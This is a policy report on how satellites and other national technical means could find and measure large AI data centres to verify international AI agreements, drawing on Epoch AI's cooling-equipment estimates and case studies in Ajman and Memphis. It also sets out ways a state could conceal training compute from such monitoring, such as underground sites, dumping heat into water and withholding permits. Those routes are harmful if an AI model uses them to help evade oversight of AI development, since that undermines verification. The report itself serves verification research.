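# Detecting large AI computing facilities by national technical means

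## What national technical means are and what a data centre shows the outside world

National technical means (NTM) are the satellites, sensors and signals-collection systems a state uses to check another state's conduct without entering its territory. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote them into arms control agreements in the early 1970s, when Moscow objected to inspectors on its soil and satellites could already count missile silos. Researchers who study possible international agreements on artificial intelligence have since proposed using the same tools to monitor the large data centres where companies and governments train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which need so much electricity and cooling that the building housing them is conspicuous. How much a foreign observer could learn about the building from outside, in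 a state that does not want to be watched, depends on the sensors, what the building gives off, and what the observer wants to know.

### The term and how far it stretches

The phrase "national technical means" (NTM) dates from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the governments deliberately left it undefined. Richard Helms, the US Director of Central Intelligence, explained in 1971 that the vagueness protected intelligence methods and avoided offending Soviet sensitivities about sovereignty. "The Soviets themselves are very anxious that it not be discussed," he said, in remarks republished by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. The Pentagon dropped the abbreviation from its official dictionary in 2019, and an Army manual that year gave the satellites a new name. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, still used the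 phrase when it expired.

Arms control specialists have settled on a fairly narrow meaning of the term. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, counts photoreconnaissance satellites, radar installations and electronic surveillance as national technical means. She distinguishes them from inspections because they operate outside the other country. She adds that both governments would run these systems even without a treaty, because they supply basic intelligence. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, uses the term more narrowly, for state-owned technologies that verify a treaty remotely. He puts spies, whistleblowers, the monitoring of purchases and even intercepted communications under other headings.

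Much of the writing on AI uses "national technical means" more loosely. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to anything a nation can do without the suspected state's approval, including remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise lists "intelligence-gathering" alongside satellites and seismographs.

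Extending the term "national technical means" to human sources matters for two reasons. First, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that arms control treaties from 1972 onwards forbid the parties to interfere with each other's national technical means. That promise makes sense for satellites, but no state promises to leave foreign spies alone. Second, satellites pass over every country, whereas a whistleblower must know something and be willing to talk. An author who writes that national technical means would find a hidden data centre may mean informants rather than satellites, so it helps to check which.

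### The sensors

Electro-optical satellites make pictures from reflected visible and near-infrared sunlight. Their resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. At ten metres, the resolution of the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, an analyst can see cleared land and the outline of a new building. Recognising the parts of a data centre requires 50 centimetres or better, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and the small fans on some cooling units are visible only at finer than 30 centimetres. Cloud, smoke and darkness block the view of a site, and the roof always hides the interior. Governments keep the resolution of their own reconnaissance satellites secret, but it is presumably better than that of the images companies sell.

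Thermal infrared sensors record the heat that surfaces emit, so they work day and night. Their images are coarser than visible-light images, and cloud blocks both. SatVu's HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, resolves 3.5 metres, which is unusually sharp for a commercial thermal satellite. Thermal sensors detect only the outermost surface, so they can show a warm roof or row of fans but not the machine underneath.

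Synthetic aperture radar sends out microwave pulses and builds an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it gets almost no return from anything under water. Commercial radar satellites now resolve details well under a metre. The echoes reveal shape and surface texture but not temperature, and the pulses do not pass through a metal roof.

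Signals intelligence (SIGINT) comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. Its usefulness depends on what the intercepts contain rather than on a resolution in metres. Encryption makes many intercepts unreadable, and fibre-optic cable radiates almost nothing that a distant antenna could pick up.

Measurement and signature intelligence (MASINT) covers physical traces such as heat, vibration, chemicals and magnetic fields, so strictly speaking it includes thermal imagery. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists geophysical MASINT among the intelligence operations that might locate AI hardware. The range of detection depends on the trace. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, but a short distance from a data centre, the hum of its fans and transformers is lost in the noise of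 traffic and ordinary industry.

### A large data centre from the outside

A data centre's main building is the data hall, which houses the racks of servers. It is usually the largest building on the site, with a flat or gently sloping roof, often pale to reflect the sun. These features alone are weak evidence of a data centre, because a warehouse looks much the same. If only trucks and loading bays surround the building, it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' guide.

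The equipment around the hall gives better evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents a public catalogue of AI data centres, the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation distinguishes these sites from warehouses and factories.

Cooling towers stand in rectangular clusters, each with one or more large circular fans. The fans at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, are 5.5 metres across. Air-cooled chillers look like shipping containers with a grid of smaller fans on top, while water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, out of sight. The backup generators, mostly diesel, are thin rectangular boxes in regular rows along the hall. They have no fans on top but sometimes have visible exhaust stacks.

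The substation lowers the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use. In the United States it is typically an open grey lot with transformers and thin steel frames that cast sharp shadows. In China and the Gulf it is often in its own building. The power lines to it may run on towers or underground. Some sites also generate their own electricity with gas turbines, which have round exhaust stacks and are larger than the backup generators.

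Fibre-optic lines, which carry data in and out, are the least visible connection because there is nothing to photograph once the trench is filled. They do affect where companies build, though. Epoch AI observes that many new American sites cluster near major power infrastructure and fibre networks.

A data centre's visible features don't reliably show whether it is used for AI. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, though Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. A substation next to a data hall may supply a neighbouring site. Overhead images don't show the chips themselves. The closest evidence comes from images taken during construction, before the roof is closed, when the foundations can indicate how many rows of racks the builders plan.

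### Why the electricity comes out as heat

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat. Its chips compute by charging and discharging billions of tiny circuits, which warms the silicon and wiring. The energy that fans give to the cooling air also turns into heat as the air slows. Data leaves the building as faint pulses of light that carry negligible energy, whereas the metal leaving an aluminium smelter stores part of the energy used to make it.

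The heat cannot stay inside either, because the chips would soon overheat and shut down. A site that draws 40 megawatts (MW) therefore has to remove about 40 MW of heat for as long as it runs. Removing all of it by evaporation would take roughly 16 litres of water every second. The cooling plant has to be large enough for this load, so Epoch AI can estimate a site's power from the number and size of its cooling units.

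Heat is harder to disguise than a building's appearance, but a data centre can release it where a satellite may not detect it. Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed sites, but they also list two ways around it, which are building underground and discharging heat into a large body of water.

### From a training run to megawatts

An agreement might forbid training runs above a certain number of arithmetic operations, but a satellite can photograph only physical equipment such as cooling fans and electrical transformers. Three quantities connect the number of operations to this visible equipment.

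IT power is the electric power that the computing equipment alone draws. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total facility power divided by IT power, so a PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other overheads add a fifth to IT power. Operators usually report a yearly average, which for Google was 1.09 in 2025. The peak PUE, when cooling works hardest, is the relevant figure for the size of the plant. Epoch AI assumes a peak of 1.2 at companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 elsewhere. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Sites mix chips of several makes and generations, and this unit puts them on one scale.

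Take a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations that lasts 100 days. Assume that each H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, that training achieves 40% of that speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and that each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts including overheads. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. Then:

- 10<sup>26</sup> operations ÷ 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.16 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second
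- 40% of 10<sup>15</sup> = 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second from each chip
- 1.16 × 10<sup>19</sup> ÷ 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 29,000 chips
- 29,000 chips × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 40 MW

The 1.4 kilowatts is an assumption, and if anything a low one. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the network add to that. Epoch AI calculates the server's share for Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other makers' chips, it multiplies chip power by 1.74 to cover both the server and the network, a factor based on a newer Nvidia system. As a rough guide, applying that factor to the H100 gives 1.2 kilowatts of IT power per chip, and a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4 raises this to between 1.5 and 1.7 kilowatts. At the upper end, the same cluster needs 49 MW.

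The other assumptions move the answer much further.

| Assumption changed | H100 chips | Total power at 1.4 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|
| None (100 days, 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second) | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| Run lasts 30 days | 96,000 | 135 MW |
| Run lasts a year | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| 8-bit arithmetic, about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second | 14,600 | 20 MW |

The last row depends on a choice of numerical precision that no outside observer can see. The figure of 10<sup>15</sup> is for 16-bit numbers; the chip runs about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes that most leading training runs now use 8-bit numbers, and it defines the H100-equivalent at that precision.

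Newer chips further reduce the power a site needs. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, puts that site at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, or 1.2 kilowatts each. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW for late 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. The 100-day run in 8-bit arithmetic needs about 17 MW of IT power at the first ratio and about 6 MW at the second. With a PUE of 1.2, the second figure comes to under 8 MW for the whole facility.

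That drop matters because *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the size above which satellites reliably detect a data centre at 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The paper takes this figure from an earlier estimate, so it is better treated as an order of magnitude than as a measured limit. A run that needed a 40 MW site under the first set of assumptions could fit below 10 MW with chips a few years newer, or come close to it on old chips if the operator waited a year. If a rule sets its limit in operations, a search designed around megawatts will need repeated adjustment to keep matching it.

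Inferring a training run from a photograph involves all the same unknowns, plus the data centre's actual power use. The visible equipment indicates how much power the site can draw, but Epoch AI estimates that data centres draw only 60–80% of their capacity on average.

### Finding a site, measuring it, learning its use

Monitoring a data centre involves three tasks. Discovery is finding a site that its owner has not reported. Measurement is estimating how much computing the site could do. Attribution of use is learning who runs the machines and for what purpose. Each task requires different evidence, so an observer who succeeds at one can still fail at another.

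Specialists disagree about how reliably unknown data centres can be discovered. Koopmanschap and Barten treat discovery as reliable for sites above 10 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' guide, written by a trained imagery analyst, doubts that analysts can find even sites of 50 to 100 MW or more "from scratch" in satellite pictures, because the buildings may be too generic. Part of the disagreement comes from whether the analyst already knows where to look. Recognising a data centre in a picture centred on it is much easier than finding one in a whole province, and Epoch AI mostly begins with company announcements, news reports and existing databases. A state hiding a data centre would publish none of these. Until someone tests a search without such hints, the more cautious view is better supported.

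A site can be easy to find but hard to measure. The location and purpose of Amazon's buildings, for example, may be public, but with no cooling units to count, an observer cannot estimate their power in the usual way. Even a good power estimate does not identify the type of chip, and the Omaha ratios show that a change of hardware can nearly triple the computing per megawatt.

A data centre's use is its hardest feature to observe. A 40 MW site gives off the same heat whether it trains a new model, answers questions from users of an old one or simulates the weather. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely even to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Companies also rent capacity from one another under secret contracts, and Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal the tenant or its share of the capacity. Epoch AI marks the user of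 the Omaha site as "speculative", even though the owner is known and the site is in an open country. Motive is harder still to determine, because verification tools can establish what happened but not why (Silverstein, 2023, *Verifying Compliance*).

Attribution can also come before discovery. An informant might describe a forbidden training project in detail without knowing where the machines are, or customs records might show that a country imported 30,000 chips but not where they went. Analysts then have to search satellite images for a building that fits the evidence.

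### False alarms, misses and rarity

Any search makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a building wrongly flagged as a target, such as a warehouse with large rooftop air conditioners or an ordinary commercial data centre. A false negative is a real target that the search misses, such as a cluster of AI chips in an old factory with its cooling indoors. For a given sensor and method, reducing one usually increases the other. For example, an analyst who flags every building with fans and a substation will miss few targets but raise many false alarms. Requiring every textbook feature reduces the false alarms but misses any site with an unusual design.

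The probability that a flagged building is an undeclared AI data centre depends partly on the base rate, meaning the share of all candidate buildings that really are targets. Undeclared AI data centres, if a country has any, would be a tiny handful among an enormous number of large buildings. Even a method that flags nearly every target and clears nearly every other building would therefore produce many false alarms, which can easily outnumber the true ones. Such a method shortens the list, but what remains has to be checked with a sharper image, an intercept, a source on the ground or a challenge inspection, which is a visit that one party demands because of a suspicion.

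Those checks cost money and strain goodwill, and Silverstein warns that a system that reports every minor infraction can undermine the agreement it serves. Nobody can count misses directly, because the observer does not know what the search passed over. Arms control has never required zero misses. The American standard that Woolf describes requires confidence in detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. Under that standard, the acceptable miss rate for AI depends on how much computing a violator needs and how quickly it could use it.

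## How Epoch AI estimates power and chips from cooling equipment

The fullest public attempt to measure AI data centres from above is the catalogue that Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, opened in November 2025. It began with 13 large American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). It now covers 96 sites in the United States and abroad. Each entry gives estimates of IT power, computing capacity and cost, and a timeline of what dated satellite images show. Epoch AI buys its sharpest images from companies such as Airbus and Vantor, so a government with its own reconnaissance satellites could presumably repeat that part of the work. Its staff also read permits, company reports and news, which a secretive state would not publish.

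### Finding and recognising a site

Epoch AI's staff first learn of most sites from something they have read. For example, they learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. After reading that some of these were in Madison County, they looked over satellite images of the area and zoomed in on a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. The search went quickly because they knew which county to look in and had a known building for comparison.

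Epoch AI's staff sometimes discover a site while looking through images. They came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking nearby for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre, in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, but they were looking at the park only because they already knew of Meta's project. Before accepting a building as an AI data centre, they look for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. When the images don't establish the location, they use AI tools to search for documents, and they often find a more precise address in a permit.

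### From fans to megawatts

Once the staff have located a site, they want to know its power, because they can estimate its computing capacity and cost from that. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that they often have little direct information about power, and that cooling equipment is a useful substitute.

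An analyst first decides what type of cooling unit the image shows, then counts the units and the fans on each. The diameter of the fans and the floor space of the unit also matter. To turn these features into megawatts, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression, a statistical formula that predicts one quantity from others. For an air-cooled chiller, the formula predicts cooling capacity from the number of fans. Cooling towers have a separate formula. Two further steps then lead to the power of the site:

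- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the cooling plant removes from power supplies and lighting, in addition to heat from the IT equipment. The plant's capacity therefore lies between the IT power and the total facility power, so the overhead is between 1 and the peak PUE.

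Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well the first step can work. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From those features the model predicts a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document for the site gives the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. The cooling industry counts every 3 gallons per minute as one "cooling tower ton", which equals 4,396 watts of heat. The permit therefore implies:

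- 144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons
- 48,160 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, which confirms that the staff identified the towers correctly and sized them well. Both figures describe the plant as designed, because the conversion assumes a standard amount of heat for each gallon, so they don't show how much heat the towers remove on a particular day.

The near-perfect match on cooling does not extend to IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, so 210 MW of cooling should correspond to between 175 and 210 MW of IT power. Yet its Omaha entry lists only 79 MW for each of the three operating buildings. Neither the entry nor the description of the method explains the gap. Google may have installed far more cooling than its computers need, or Epoch AI's staff may have adjusted the estimate using other evidence.

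### How large the errors are

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's actual capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on its operating point. An earlier version of the method, which 404 Media quotes, attributed this range to fan speed, which a still photograph can't show. For the Omaha building, the range would be 105 to 421 MW.

Epoch AI reports that it has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. In other cases it had only an indirect reference, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips, and its estimates fell between 77% and 118% of the reference value.

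Those percentages overstate the model's accuracy. The largest error was originally bigger, but the staff then tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. A model usually fits the data it was tuned on better than new data, so the range is weak evidence of how the model would perform on an unfamiliar site. A footnote to the method gives a broader range, with estimates of IT power expected to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

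Under that standard, an estimate of 100 MW means that the true figure has a four-in-five chance of lying between 71 and 140 MW. Suppose an agreement required states to declare every site above 100 MW. If errors in both directions are equally likely, an undeclared site estimated at 140 MW would have about a one-in-ten chance of being under the limit. That estimate would justify asking questions, but a government might want more evidence before accusing another of a violation.

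More sources can narrow the range. At Stargate Abilene, a data centre in Texas that OpenAI uses, the staff had six estimates of each building's total power, some from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the staff settled on 147 MW. Abilene's builder, Crusoe, had published figures for both power and chips, so the staff did not have to rely on the cooling estimate alone.

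### Misread condensers and buildings without fans

The factor of 1.4 is little help if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch's staff took the units at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which can look like cooling towers from above but remove far less heat for a given flow of air because they don't evaporate water. A smaller mistake of this kind, at a site with no documents to consult, could easily produce a believable number and go unnoticed.

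Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data centre, whose cooling system is hard to analyse from directly above. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) describes an Indiana site with no external cooling equipment and an estimated 1,037 MW of IT power, the most of any site in the catalogue. Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity from regulatory filings, third-party reports and the efficiency of its chips, and used satellite images to follow construction.

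Counting fans does not work at all for the biggest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of. An observer who found the same buildings in a closed country could easily see that they were enormous. Without the filings, however, the observer would have to estimate their power from the size of the buildings and the electrical equipment around them, and Epoch AI publishes no comparable error figure for estimates made this way.

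### From megawatts to chips

The staff sometimes know how many chips a site contains, and in that case they can work out its IT power directly. Epoch AI trusts this calculation more than the cooling model, but the necessary information is harder to get. More often the calculation runs in the other direction:

- Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated power of one AI chip. The server overhead covers the other parts in the same server, such as ordinary processors and memory, while the IT overhead covers equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. For a recent Nvidia system, Epoch AI puts the server overhead at 1.53 and the IT overhead at 1.14. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the facility needs 2.44 watts for each watt used by an AI chip, so the chips account for only about 41% of the power at peak operation.

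To convert chips into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's staff multiply the number of chips by each chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, then divide by the H100's speed, 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. They take these speeds from manufacturers' data sheets, so the result is a theoretical maximum.

To use the formula, the staff must assume which chips are inside, based on the company and the date. They keep separate estimates of which companies own which chips, and assume that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. For example, they assume that a Google data centre running in early 2026 contains a mix of two generations of the TPU, Google's own AI chip.

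The Omaha entry shows how much this assumption matters. All the buildings have the same estimated IT power, but the dates at which they start operating bring different chips. The increases in the site's total computing capacity as each building opens are as follows:

| Omaha building | Start of operation | Added IT power | Added H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
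| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The last building would add ten times as much computing as the first for the same power. An error of a factor of 1.4 in the power estimate is small by comparison. The table also shows that an analyst who gets the start date wrong by a year may assume the wrong generation of chips. Epoch AI infers some of these dates from construction progress. It judged the first building to be operating because the roof had been finished for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked complete for five.

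### A site in Inner Mongolia

The data centre company VNET is building a large campus in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia in northern China. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that four operating buildings there have 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100-equivalents. It projects 700 MW for late 2027. The images are detailed enough to follow construction building by building. In February 2025, for instance, five buildings had chillers in place but no finished roofs.

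Epoch AI counts chillers the same way in Ulanqab as in Nebraska, but there is less supporting evidence for Ulanqab. The Omaha estimate draws on regulatory filings, and its entry links to a draft air permit with details of the cooling towers. The Ulanqab entry mentions no filings and links to no source documents.

In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air quality permit because its backup generators burn diesel. The permit gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak power, although the largest AI sites increasingly install less. Some applications also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. For Ulanqab, an analyst has no such documents to use to check whether a chiller was misidentified or some of the units are spares. The entry's cost estimate of $8.4 billion can't serve as a check either, because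 Epoch AI calculated it by multiplying 221 MW by its standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt.

An analyst may also be able to check a power estimate by counting a substation's outdoor transformers and comparing them with equipment of known capacity. In China, transformers are often indoors, so only the cables leaving the building are visible.

The opening dates at Ulanqab also come from a rule of thumb that each building starts operating three months after its structure is complete. The staff allowed six months for the first building in Omaha and eight for the second. Longer fit-outs at Ulanqab would mean that its capacity came online later than estimated.

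The chip is the least certain input. Epoch AI estimates that the campus uses the Ascend 910C, a Huawei AI chip, and labels ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, as the "speculative" owner and user, so any inference from the owner to the chip is even less certain. Other entries in the catalogue show how a different chip would change the computing estimate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) covers a campus in the same region that uses Huawei chips and for which company disclosures were available. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) covers a site in Hebei province that the staff believe uses the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. The table multiplies Ulanqab's 221 MW by the ratio of computing to power at each site.

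| Site | Assumed chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW | Ulanqab at the same ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 557 | 123,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 | 105,000 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 189 | 42,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Recent Nvidia chips | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 | 273,000 |

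The same buildings and chillers could therefore support between 42,000 and 273,000 H100-equivalents, a more than sixfold range. The top figure would require chips that the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, but analysts could not rule it out from a satellite image.

This difficulty arises in practice with the estimates for Alibaba's site. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer*, a page of annotated images, lists the site at 85 MW and 66,000 H100-equivalents. The directory entry lists twice the power and half the computing capacity, although the latest image behind each estimate dates from 22 or 23 December 2025. Buildings nearly finished in that image may account for some of the extra power, but they can't explain the lower computing capacity, which suggests that Epoch AI's staff changed their minds about the chips.

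In that December image, some of the chillers on two buildings appeared to have snow in their fan openings. Warm air from a running chiller would have melted the snow, so those units were probably idle while others did the cooling. The number of installed chillers may therefore overstate what a site is using, though an observer can't count on snow to reveal which units are idle.

### Heim and Pilz's objection

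Before Epoch AI had published any of this, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, doubted that satellite images would be much use for tracking it. They argued in late 2024 that the number and type of chips at a site and its power consumption are all difficult to extract from images. The Federation of American Scientists, whose guide reports their argument, accepts that images can't show indoor hardware but replies that they can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity.

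On power, the objection now looks too strong. When the cooling units are visible and correctly identified, a measurement with an uncertainty factor of 1.4 is useful, since an analyst can easily distinguish a 30 MW site from a 300 MW one. However, Heim and Pilz were discussing consumption, while Epoch AI measures capacity, which typical sites use only in part. The uncertainty can also be much larger. For xAI's site in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists puts Epoch AI's estimates at roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published expected capacity of 300 MW.

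The objection is valid for chip type, because Epoch AI has not found a way to identify the type from an image. It instead infers the type from sales data, company statements and dates. The formula for the number of chips divides by the power of each chip, which depends on the type. If an observer learns the type from another source, the chip count has about the same error as the power estimate. Otherwise, the chip count and the figure in H100-equivalents are little better than guesses.

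This makes the method better suited to checking limits on the electric capacity of data centres, which is the quantity best estimated from cooling equipment, than limits on chips or computing capacity. Checking those would require information that the images don't contain.

### How much depends on public records

The catalogue's coverage gives some idea of how much AI computing capacity analysts can find through open sources. At launch, its 13 sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had delivered worldwide, a share Epoch AI rounded to 15%. By 16 September 2026 the share had reached 44% across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 6 November 2026 is 45%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. The catalogue has since grown to 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power, but the published share is still 45%.

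Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so that figure is not a detection rate. Much of the missing 55% may be in places where nobody has looked. Some of it is probably in data centres under 100 MW, which are less likely to make the news and could add up to a significant amount of computing. The interval is so wide that, even with sales data for the world's AI chips, the staff can't say whether the computing they have yet to locate is a fifth of the total or more than two thirds.

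Most of the leads that turned up the 45% came from news and announcements, not from satellites. A secretive state could cut off most of these leads by forbidding companies and local officials to discuss a project. It could also withhold the permits that reveal generators and planned buildings, and the company reports that name the chips. Epoch AI sometimes uses drones to film a site or take thermal images, which help show whether the site is running and what kind of cooling it has. A foreign observer could not fly a drone over a closed country without permission.

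The regression would still be usable under such secrecy because it is based on the specifications of cooling products and on sites where the staff could check their answers, neither of which depends on the observed state's cooperation. An observer who already knew the location of a hidden site with visible chillers could still estimate its power, though with fewer chances to catch a mistake. The estimate would be less reliable if the state used unfamiliar cooling equipment.

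Ulanqab is only a partial test of these conditions, because nobody there is trying to hide. VNET announced the signing ceremony for its campus and has said the site is oriented towards large language models. The city had attracted 84 data centre projects by the end of 2025, most of them for AI, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). Alibaba, Huawei, Apple and DeepSeek have built there. With so many similar projects in one city, an analyst without the public announcements could estimate a campus's power from its chillers and still not know whose it was.

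## Checking construction and operation in Ajman, Memphis and Texas

Epoch AI's cooling model estimates how much power a data centre could draw once it is complete. Anyone monitoring an agreement would also want to know how far construction has got and whether the computers are running, without having to take the owner's word for it. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with public statements about two sites. One was under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and the other was Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI was already running in Memphis, Tennessee. Neither site is secret, so the analyst could check the images against press releases, permit data and a utility's figures.

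### Ajman

In October 2024 Khazna Data Centers, the largest builder of data centres in the Middle East and North Africa, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman with 20 data halls of 5 MW each. It would be the largest data centre in the region. The analyst compared Khazna's announcements with free images of the site from Sentinel-2 and sharper ones from Google Earth.

| Date | Khazna's announcement | What the image shows |
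|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | | Two fenced construction yards and some white storage units |
| 14 October 2024 | | The outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground |
| 15 October 2024 | Ground broken; site operational by the third quarter of 2025 | |
| 16 November 2024 | | The dark line is the start of a paved road |
| 3 April 2025 | | Unfinished foundations, with bare ground in the east |
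| 21 April 2025 | "Steel structures" complete; initial phase due in December 2026 | |
| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | | Pale material, probably concrete slabs, on top of a dark foundation layer |
| 22 August 2025 | | Thin metal framing, nearly complete except at the eastern end |
| 13 November 2025 | | A roof well under way |

Khazna's first claim, that it had broken ground, is correct. Even at ten metres per pixel, the image from the day before the announcement shows that work had started. However, the claim is a weak one because almost any digging counts as breaking ground.

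The claim about steel is harder to defend. The Federation of American Scientists argues mainly from the image of 3 April, when the foundations were incomplete. That image can't disprove the claim, because it was taken 18 days before Khazna's press release and work could have continued in between. The image of 28 May, five weeks after the release, is better evidence. The building was still largely at the foundation stage, and a frame standing in April would have been visible. If "steel structures" meant the main building's frame, the claim was false, and the frame was still unfinished four months later.

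The study acknowledges that Khazna might define the phrase differently. It could conceivably refer to steel inside the foundations or to parts waiting in a workshop, and satellite images cannot rule out either reading. The study also suggests that Khazna was being optimistic or wanted the project to seem ahead of schedule, which is plausible, but images cannot show motive. The drafters of an agreement could avoid such disputes by tying declarations to something an outsider can see, such as a closed roof over the whole hall.

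Khazna's start date slipped as well. In October 2024 the company expected the site to be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and complete within 15 months, or by January 2026. This was ambitious, since data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the study. The frame was still unfinished in late August, so the company could not meet the original date. The later date, December 2026, is 26 months after the announcement and within the usual range, but it applies only to an "initial project phase" that Khazna did not define.

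### Construction as advance warning

From Ajman and other sites, the study derives a sequence of construction stages that an analyst can follow from orbit:

- site clearing
- planning of the data hall
- foundations
- steel framing
- roofing
- cladding
- cooling equipment and substations
- commissioning

An analyst who knows which stage a site has reached can estimate how much work remains. Large sites typically take 18 months or more to build, so a government would have many chances to photograph one before it opened. The series of Ajman images has a gap of four and a half months, from November to April, because the analyst used free archives. A government could photograph the site more often with its own satellites, or buy commercial images, which cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each.

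The earliest Ajman image also shows the limits of such a warning. It predates Khazna's announcement by more than five months, but the two fenced yards it shows could have become almost anything. The analyst knew to look there only because Khazna later announced the project. It is a separate question whether anyone could have found the site from images alone.

Khazna overstated its progress, whereas a government evading a limit would have reason to understate its own. Images should be at least as good at exposing an understatement. A company that claims to have put up steel can argue about what it meant if images show none, but a government that denies building anything can't make that argument once images show a standing frame.

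### Substations and turbines in Memphis

The study tested whether equipment could be identified at an operating site, Colossus, which xAI says holds 200,000 AI chips. This test is not an independent check on Epoch AI, because the study's author had helped annotate Epoch AI's satellite images.

An image from October 2025 shows three substations. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had published a map in July 2024 giving the capacities of two of them, an existing 8 MW substation and a planned 150 MW one. The third is roughly the same size as the 150 MW substation, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

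The utility's figures support this. In May 2025 it reported that xAI was receiving 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one, and that it was building another to supply a further 150 MW, for a total of 300 MW. But the utility had published these figures five months before the image was taken, so this was not a blind test. The inference also relied on a neighboring substation of known capacity that the same utility had built for the same customer. In a closed country, an analyst would have to use a substation elsewhere for comparison and would be less sure that the two were alike.

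Substations limit only the power a site draws from the grid. Colossus also had gas turbines, and people publicly disputed how many. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, arranged for an aircraft to photograph the site, and the pictures, dated 31 March 2025, showed 35 turbines.

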